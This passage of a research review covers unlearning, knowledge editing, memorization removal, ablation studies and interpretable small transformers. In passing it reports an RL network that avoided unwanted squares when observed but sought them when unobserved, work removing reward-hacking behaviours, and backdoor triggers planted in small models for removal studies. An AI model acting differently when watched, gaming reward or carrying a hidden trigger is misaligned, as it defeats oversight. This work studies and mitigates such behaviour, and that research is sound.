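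All three methods could usually change one fact without much damage to the others, although ROME failed about 5% of the time. Making ten different changes at once required a rank of at least 64. Iofinova and Alistarh also tried to make the model forget a whole relationship by training it to give the same object for every subject. This worked, but accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 70–80%. They found this surprising, because the model could have left its stored facts alone and learned to give one answer whenever that relationship came up.

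In a second version, two relationships always had matching answers. Editing a fact about the first with ROME always worked, but it changed the matching fact in only 90% of cases. Full fine-tuning made the model forget the first relationship but left the second almost intact, so anyone could still recover the forgotten answers by asking about the second. Low-rank edits removed more of the second relationship, which is a reason to prefer them here even though full fine-tuning is the more powerful method.

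A third version had chains of facts, such as Mary's employer, the employer's city and Mary's city. Editing Mary's employer almost never changed her city. The model had probably stored the cities separately instead of deriving them, since it could hold only about 80,000 subjects in this version. If so, Mary's city did not depend on her employer in the model, and the failure was due as much to what the model learned as to the editing methods.

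Iofinova and Alistarh also checked whether patching shows which layers to edit. Patching pointed to the first block at the subject's position, which is where ROME worked best. But fine-tuning often did the least damage in the last block, which the patching results gave little reason to choose. So finding where a fact has its effect did not reliably show where to edit it, even in a model with only six blocks.

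### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

These edits all have to deal with wherever training happened to put the knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead choose the neurons before training starts. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a set of neurons to hold the unwanted ability, and label some of the data that teaches it.
2. Run each example through the whole network as usual and calculate the error.
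3. On labelled examples, block the error signal (the gradient) from reaching neurons outside the chosen set.
4. After training, delete the chosen neurons.

The third step takes one line of code. It replaces a neuron's activation h with

m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The activation stays the same for any m. With m = 1 the neuron learns normally, and with m = 0 the error signal stops there.

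Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the other 16, and penalized unnecessary activity. A new decoder trained only on the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0–4.

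Leaving a class out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a network's representations lack information about it. When an autoencoder was trained on only five of the digits, a decoder could still reconstruct the other five from its codes with little error. Similarly, probes can find a class in an image classifier that wasn't trained on it. Routing combined with the penalty kept out information that filtering the data would not have.

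In another experiment, a network learned to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, but the researchers wanted it to reach only one kind. They could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and they used those episodes to route learning into two separate modules. With 5% of squares under observation, the network running on the module for the wanted squares did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%. An ordinary network trained with penalties learned to avoid the unwanted squares when observed and to seek out nearby ones when not.

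The main test of deletion used a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons, routed selected words from stories about forests and trees to them, and deleted the neurons after training. They then retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, a model trained without those stories resisted relearning better than the routed model. When some labels were missing, the routed model resisted relearning better than a model trained without the labelled stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

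Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with missing labels to what they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories builds useful features in the chosen neurons. Unlabelled forest stories then activate those features too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on texts about hazardous biology by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair on web text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation only lowered the biology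 figure to 0.17, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. However, retraining on only two texts is a mild test of whether the knowledge returns.

### Masking the weights instead

Routing gradients at activations can leave a neuron's outgoing weights free to learn. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and one output, y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, and the experimenter wants neuron 2 to hold an ability. Blocking the gradient at h₁ stops neuron 1's incoming weights from changing. But the gradient for its outgoing weight v₁ is the error signal at y multiplied by h₁. This gradient doesn't pass through the block, so v₁ still learns from the labelled example. In a deeper network, the block also changes the signal that reaches earlier layers through h₁.

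Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fix this with selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those for weights outside the chosen set to zero. They also switch off the chosen weights on some examples known to be harmless, so that the network learns to work without them.

The test used a model with 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. In each layer, 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads were reserved for Spanish. Even when 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model after deletion was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the number of reserved neurons stayed the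 same. Training on unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

Shilov and colleagues ran a harder relearning test on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They used masking to remove biology, then fine-tuned the whole model until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The masked model took 350 steps. A model trained without the biology articles took 325, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well took 350. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, took only 50. Masking therefore left the model close to one that had never learned biology, while RMU mostly hid the knowledge. Masking required 5% to 6% more computation for the same general performance.

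Later work applied routing to larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with a small module of neurons for each restricted subject. After they deleted a module, the model performed close to one trained without that subject, and it resisted relearning about as well when they fine-tuned it on roughly half a million tokens of the subject. As a share of an ordinary model's training, the deficit on the removed subjects grew with model size, though Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. Adding the subjects to a filtered model with LoRA worked about as well in most tests, but LoRA modules interfered with one another when several were active.

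In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since added neurons to pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters and used routing on those neurons to remove unintended ways of earning reward. So routing and deletion have the same kind of effect in small and much larger models. However, Alex Cloud is an author of all four papers, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

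### Removing memorized text from models that already exist

Routing can't remove what a model has already learned elsewhere in its weights. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that can, using TinyMem, a set of small transformers they trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text. They planted sequences in the training data for the models to memorize. These were either "noise", ordinary sequences with random changes, or "backdoors", in which a trigger makes the model repeat one token. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its beginning, produced the rest exactly.

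They compared 17 methods on the small models. Three change the original training, three fine-tune the finished model, five delete neurons and six delete individual weights. Their preferred method, BalancedSubnet, searches for weights that the model needs for memorized sequences but not for other text, and sets them to zero.

Eight of the deletion methods were then tested on Pythia, a family of pretrained language models, at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows the share of sequences still memorized and, after the slash, the perplexity. Lower perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text better.

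| Method | What it deletes | Small model, noise | Small model, backdoors | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | nothing | 13% / 56.9 | 100% / 63.2 | 89% / 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 0% / 69.9 | 100% / 63.0 | 14% / 27.0 |
| Slimming | neurons | 0% / 62.1 | 100% / 63.0 | 58% / 20.1 |
| Activations | neurons | 0% / 58.9 | 100% / 63.2 | 7% / 25.5 |
| Greedy | weights | 0% / 70.9 | 95% / 105.2 | 1% / 34.6 |
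| Durable | weights | 0.2% / 58.8 | 94% / 190.0 | 6% / 33.1 |
| Durable-aggregate | weights | 0.4% / 71.5 | 100% / 612.5 | 5% / 38.7 |
| Subnet | weights | 0% / 60.4 | 97% / 109.8 | 3% / 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 0% / 57.2 | 0% / 71.9 | 7% / 22.7 |

Every method reduced memorization in the large model, but most raised perplexity more than BalancedSubnet did. Slimming, which had removed all the noise from the small model, left more than half of the memorized sequences in Pythia. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, BalancedSubnet cut memorization from 53% to 9% and raised perplexity only from 22.0 to 23.0. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that methods developed on TinyMem work on production-grade models "out-of-the-box".

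The Pythia test supports a narrower conclusion. The deletion methods carried over to Pythia, but Sakarvadia and colleagues had tuned their settings again. They left out three deletion methods that were too slow or needed too much memory, and they ran Greedy only once. They did not test the methods that change the original training on large models, but inferred that these would fail there because they had failed on the small ones. The Pythia test also left out backdoors, which only BalancedSubnet among the deletion methods had removed from the small language model. The score requires an exact match, so changing one word in each passage would bring it to zero. It also cannot distinguish deletion from suppression, as a relearning test might.

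A later comparison casts doubt on the main result as well. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, report that BalancedSubnet left 86.7% of the sequences memorized in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where Sakarvadia and colleagues had reported 6.5%. On the smaller Pythia it left 5.9%, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 31.5. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned BalancedSubnet less carefully. Some of their other figures, including its running time on the larger model, match the original paper's to the second decimal place, so it isn't clear how much they reran. BalancedSubnet can probably work on a large model with the right settings, but researchers can't tell from the small models what those settings are.

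## Removing units from image classifiers, from small to large

Researchers have removed units from image classifiers ranging from a network with 30 hidden neurons to one with 101 layers. This range makes image classifiers useful for studying the effects of size, but the images are real, so nobody knows in advance what the neurons should be doing. This applies even to handwritten digits, which are simple and often treated as toy data, but were written by people rather than generated synthetically.

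### A digit classifier with 30 hidden neurons

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons on 60,000 handwritten digits. It classified 94.64% of 10,000 new digits correctly. They then removed the neurons in the first hidden layer one at a time by setting each neuron's incoming weights to zero. The network has no biases, so this is the same as zero ablation.

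| Neuron removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points, 6 and 8 about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly hurts 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mainly hurts 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Three other neurons mattered as little as neuron 6, and their incoming weights had barely moved from their random starting values. Across 400 neurons in 20 more networks, the more the distribution of a neuron's weights had changed in training, the more its removal tended to hurt performance. The digits that depended on just a few neurons differed from network to network.

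Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs, and some pairs did more damage than the two single lesions added together. When they removed neurons 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s it had got right after either single lesion. They take this as evidence of redundancy, but scoring answers as right or wrong can produce the same pattern when two neurons have different functions and their effects on the logits simply add up.

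The larger network in the study was VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It was trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small set of weights applied at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations. Lesion experiments usually remove the entire map and count it as one unit.

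In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters. Removing larger groups did more damage, two of the deeper layers were far more sensitive than the rest, and accuracy on some classes again went up. They report results for groups of 10% and 25% of a layer, not for single filters or chosen pairs, so these results can't be compared directly with the findings about single neurons and pairs.

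They also retrained VGG-19 after removing a quarter of the filters in one of the sensitive layers. After one pass through the 1.2 million training photographs, the correct class was among the network's top five answers nearly as often as before, within one percentage point. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining had eliminated about 80% of the layer's filters, the gap was still below four points. With that much retraining, the remaining filters and later layers can evidently compensate for the lost filters, but this doesn't mean the lost filters were redundant in the original network.

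### Selective units and overall performance

Neuron 19 in the digit network is the kind of neuron that people find easy to interpret, because it matters mostly for one class. A debate about whether such neurons are especially important had begun a year earlier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured each unit's preference for one class with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

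selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6.

They studied a digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the digit classifier, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

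Pooling the layers of that network would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and lesion damage were uncorrelated within each layer, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage fell. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found a negative correlation in the early layers but none in the later ones.

In a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret but no more important than confusing ones. This goes a little beyond the experiment, which measured how strongly units preferred a class. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to interpret but has low class selectivity if cars, buses and bicycles all activate it. In the original paper, the researchers acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features like this.

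Morcos and colleagues also removed more and more units in random order and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorized. The memorizing networks lost accuracy faster on all three datasets. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood more removals than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, robustness to removals correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914. Removing units could therefore help to pick a good network without a separate test set, at least on simple data.

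### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that most of what a unit does doesn't show up in overall accuracy. They removed single units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by more than 10 points.

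Both results can be true because overall accuracy is averaged over many classes. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Even wiping out a class lowers it by at most 0.27 points, compared with up to 10 points when there are ten classes.

Each class has only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 accuracy drops will look impressive partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing units with removing random directions. They rotated a layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. This generally did less harm to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit did to its own worst-hit class. In another test, removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units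 made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, which probably makes these figures somewhat too high but can't explain such a large difference between targeted and random removal.

Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. A simple classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time in networks it had not been trained on, far more often than guessing among the 365 classes would.

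### Training networks to be more or less selective

To find out whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss in *Selectivity considered harmful*:

L = L_class − α · SI

L_class is the usual classification loss, and SI is the average selectivity of the convolutional units. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of their datasets, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

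| Network and data | Selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | lowered from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | lowered from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | divided by 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | falls by about 1 point |
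| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | raised, with α = 5 | falls to about 25% |

A network could reduce the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, which the penalty doesn't measure. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

These results are compatible with the damage to bedroom and waterfall recognition. A network that has developed a bed unit may rely on it, even though another network can learn to recognize bedrooms without one. The training experiment shows that good classification does not require highly selective units.

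However, the importance of selective units may depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* followed ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Selective units appeared in the first few passes through the data, when removing them did harm, and then became rarer. Penalizing selectivity late in training had little effect on final accuracy, but penalizing it early interfered with learning. This is hard to reconcile with the two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet, where the penalty was part of the training loss. The network, the dataset or the strength of the penalty could explain the difference, but neither study shows which.

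### Selectivity combined with activity

The selectivity index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how active a unit is. Suppose unit A's activation averages 0.02 on cats and 0 on everything else, while unit B's averages 5 on cats and 3 on everything else. A has a selectivity of 1 and B only 0.25. But zeroing A on a typical cat picture changes the next layer's input by 0.02 times A's outgoing weights, while zeroing B changes it by 5 times B's. Unless A's outgoing weights are far larger than B's, removing B has the larger effect.

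Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, took both properties into account. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer into 16 groups of equal size, first by the difference between a unit's activity on that class and its activity on others, and then by its average activity. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

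In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing one such group from AlexNet lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases. Removing selective groups with low activity did much less damage, so averaging over all selective units, as earlier studies had done, would dilute the effect. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other groups mattered as well.

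The method may explain part of this, because setting a very active unit to zero moves it further from its usual value. In the example, replacing B's activation with its average of about 3 would change it by 2 on a cat picture instead of 5. That is still a hundred times the change for A, so the pattern would probably remain, but Hayne and colleagues only tested setting activations to zero.

They also trained linear probes on each group. The probes did well both on units that strongly preferred the class and on units that strongly preferred everything else, but removing the second kind did not affect the network's ability to recognize the class.

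The link between activity and importance may not carry over to transformers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports ablations in ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches. In its late layers, the most active components of the residual stream were more informative about the class than in earlier layers, but they now pushed the output away from the correct class. Choosing what to remove by activity alone would pick the wrong components in those layers.

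### Recent tests of claims about neurons

Another shortcut is to judge importance by the size of the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted the damage from removing it, both overall and for single classes. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, report a much weaker relationship, but their "neurons" are single weights. The largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose individual removal did the most damage, compared with about 10% by chance. Yet removing the largest 10% together left accuracy 10% to 20% below its original level even after retraining, and most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Large weights can therefore matter as a group, but removing a single weight will rarely change any answers,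 so a ranking based on individual removals is probably noisy.

Much of the recent work tests the labels, such as "bed", that researchers give to neurons. Automated methods usually pick the label whose presence in a set of images best matches the neuron's activity. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculated how many images this takes. For several common measures of the match, the error with n images shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

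Yan and colleagues compared synthetic data, where they had set the relationship between neuron and label themselves, with ImageNet. Most measures improved at about the predicted rate on both. However, AUROC, the probability that a random image with the label activates the neuron more than a random image without it, did much better on ImageNet than on the synthetic data. They suspect this is because the ImageNet test used the output units of a ResNet-50, which were trained to separate exactly those classes. The comparison did not include hidden neurons, whose labels are the ones in doubt.

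A measure that settles quickly isn't necessarily useful. Plain accuracy needed the fewest images in the simulations, but in one simulated case it barely separates the correct label from a label that never applies. The neuron in that case is active on 5% of images, and the correct label applies to 0.1%. The correct label agrees with the neuron on 95.08% of images, and the label that never applies would agree on 95%.

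Label stability can also depend on the architecture. Yan and colleagues reran the labelling method NetDissect on 100 resampled sets of images. On average, a neuron's most common label came up in 79% of the runs for ResNet-50, 91% for a vision transformer and only 28% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

Other tests provide better evidence about what activates a neuron. *LINE* (2026) describes a benchmark called CoSy, which generates images from a neuron's label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used human raters to compare five labelling methods. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron with a weighted mixture of concepts, clearly did best, as one might expect if many neurons respond to more than one thing. These tests don't remove the neuron, so they don't show whether the rest of the network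 uses it.

### What changes with size and what depends on the measure

The clearest difference in larger networks is that removing a single unit reduces overall accuracy less. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy by 44.5 points in the small digit network and by less than one point in AlexNet's convolutional layers. But one neuron is 5% of a 20-neuron layer and only 0.4% of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. The larger networks also had many more classes, so the damage was averaged over more of them. None of these studies varies these two factors separately, so the smaller damage can't be attributed to depth.

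In both small and large networks, lesions hurt some classes far more than others, usually improve a few classes, and do more damage to networks that memorize. The evidence conflicts on which layers matter most. Morcos and colleagues found that lesions in early layers did more damage in all three of their networks, but the two most sensitive layers in VGG-19 were deep. The VGG-19 experiment removed groups of similar filters, so the difference could come from the type of lesion or from the networks.

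The mix of neurons may also change with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta Neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in a separately trained model. In vision models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in neurons brought only about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons. These became more selective in larger models, while the growing majority of other neurons remained less selective. An average over all neurons would hide this difference. Dravid and colleagues did not remove the Rosetta Neurons, so it is still unknown whether large models depend on them more.

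Whether selective units are important depends mostly on the measure. Within the same network, overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class give different answers, and including activity in the calculation changes the answer again. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activity. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, whereas Li and Janson's figures suggest the reverse for the components of GPT-2 small.

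*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can affect which connections rank as most important. It studies a model of fruit fly vision that estimates motion and takes its wiring from the fly's brain. Dhawan removed each of the model's 604 types of connection in three ways, by replacing its signal with zero, with an average from other films, or with the signal from a different film. On average, only 6.6 types were in the top 20 under all three replacements for one behaviour, and 5.3 for another.

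The results also varied between 50 trained versions of the same model. With the fly's main motion-detecting cells silenced, 40 versions handled at most two of eight test films, but two versions still handled six. The versions shared a design and a task, as the 20 digit networks did, so a lesion result from one trained network may not hold even for another of the same size.

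## Small transformers whose neurons can be checked

Networks trained on logic gates or invented features are easy to check, but they have no attention layers and process no text. Small transformers are a step closer to language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. They had to discover the algorithm after training, though. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina write that findings from hand-made tasks like this one may not transfer to models of natural language.

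Researchers have since tried two ways to make transformers easier to check. Some build a chosen algorithm into the network, so they know what it is supposed to compute. Others train the network on ordinary text or code, with a restriction that pushes each neuron towards one function. People can then describe these neurons, although the descriptions still need testing.

### Compiling a program into weights

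*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. The compiled model provides ground truth because the compiler sets every weight for a known purpose. Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to test interpretability tools, and replacing parts of a trained model with compiled ones to check explanations of what the original parts do. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model.

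Compiled models are also unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition, as *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out. A method may work on them only because of these properties.

### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to be more realistic. It contains 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known algorithms. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs, and one follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 small does the recipient-finding task.

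Before training, the researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the transformer, which is either an attention head or a whole MLP layer. They then draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and train the transformer in three ways:

1. Run the transformer on the base input and penalise a wrong answer.
2. Pick a step of the algorithm, replace its value with the value it takes on the source input, and note the algorithm's new answer. Patch the assigned component of the transformer in the same way, and penalise any difference between the two answers.
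3. Pick a component with no assigned step, patch it with its value on the source input, and penalise any change in the transformer's answer.

Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (10, 20, 30). Replacing the first sum with the one from the source gives 30 + 3 = 33, so the transformer must also output 33 when the experimenter patches the component assigned to that step.

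Geiger and colleagues introduced the second kind of training in 2022 as interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the third because a network can satisfy the first two while unassigned components still affect its output. Suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the output is the sum of three components, of which only the first has an assigned step. The first computes 3x + 2, the second computes x and the third computes −x. Every answer is right, and patching the first component always has the correct effect. But the other two cancel each other, so patching either one alone changes the answer. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the third penalty, several unassigned components did affect the output. With the penalty, almost all the effects came from the assigned components.

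The 16 main models passed both patching checks on all the validation data. These checks provide weaker ground truth than compilation does, because they cover only the inputs used for the task and treat each MLP layer as one component, so they don't show what any single neuron does.

An unassigned component can also add a constant to the output without penalty, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Mean ablation would keep that constant, while zero ablation would remove it. This could explain why Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components had effects under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. They accept that the installed circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

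### Scoring the methods that search for circuits

When researchers know the true circuit, they can check which connections a circuit-finding method gets right. Otherwise they can only check whether the circuit it finds reproduces the behaviour, and many wrong circuits do that too.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 models. ACDC patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components or connections to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.

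ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects components (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, the two had performed about equally well. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version that combines gradients from several points did about as well as ACDC.

However, the way these models were trained may have favoured ACDC. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every check, and small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. But if small gradients caused the failure, the same method might do better on a model trained in the usual way.

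*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its benchmark includes four pretrained language models and one InterpBench-style model. Attribution methods and learned masks were best at finding circuits. The benchmark can score methods against the true connections only in the InterpBench-style model. For the others, it measures how well circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour.

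### Running several circuits through one layer

Each InterpBench model performs one task, so its neurons are unlikely to become polysemantic. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained transformers on several tasks at once, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of the input identifies the task. The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLP layers.

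Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the penalty on unassigned components. Gupta and colleagues had patched these one at a time, which can miss redundancy, just as single lesions can. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each unassigned component a 50% chance of being patched at every step, so that training covered many combinations.

They hoped that the shared layers would contain polysemantic neurons, but did not have time to check. The network may instead have given each task its own neurons. They also raise a problem with using such models as benchmarks. If a tool doesn't find the expected features, the tool may have failed, or training may never have produced those features. A fully compiled model avoids this ambiguity.

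### Limiting how many neurons are active

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer has no installed algorithm. It is a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. At each position in the text, only the eight neurons with the highest activations in a layer keep their values, and the rest are set to zero:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)), with K = 8

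Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons to test whether people could make sense of them. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, it then sorted 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse transformer's neurons, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary dense transformer that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would score 0.5. A dense transformer with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons.

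The model with limited active neurons needed a much larger layer than the dense transformer, which reached the same loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, and fitted a formula to their losses. By that formula, lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models, but the formula is based only on small models trained on stories.

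They also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 of its MLP neurons set to zero, it still gave "eat" 96% of that probability. Removing those 11 neurons from the intact model left 20% of it, while removing 11 random neurons changed almost nothing.

Fifteen of the 16 prompts had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the original probability. The median circuit size was 12 neurons. The table shows five of these circuits, with both percentages relative to the original probability.

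| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Probability with only the circuit's neurons | Probability without the circuit's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| cry | 15 | 99% | 1% |
| door | 49 | 95% | 2% |

The circuit for "cry" is both sufficient and necessary for predicting the word. The three neurons for "mirror" are also sufficient, but the model can predict the word almost as well without them, much as in an OR pair. A small circuit may therefore be only one of several ways the model can make a prediction, even when every neuron in it is easy to describe.

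Comparing 12 neurons with all 40,960 overstates the reduction these circuits achieve. The Jack prompt has ten words, so if each word is one token, at most 400 neurons can be active while the model processes it. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they omit any contribution from the attention layers. However, setting a neuron to zero is less disruptive here than in most networks, because nearly all neurons are already at zero.

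One neuron in the "eat" circuit responds to a character's hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues clamped it at −5 times its activation, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This supports the label "hunger", but the clamp does more than switch the neuron off. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the clamp pushes the residual stream in a direction the neuron never pushes it by itself.

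### Using readable neurons to test other methods

Korznikov and colleagues then used the Sparse Transformer to compare two popular ways of finding features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions in a long learned list. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, also using only a few active units. In the Sparse Transformer, the correct directions are the neurons' own output vectors.

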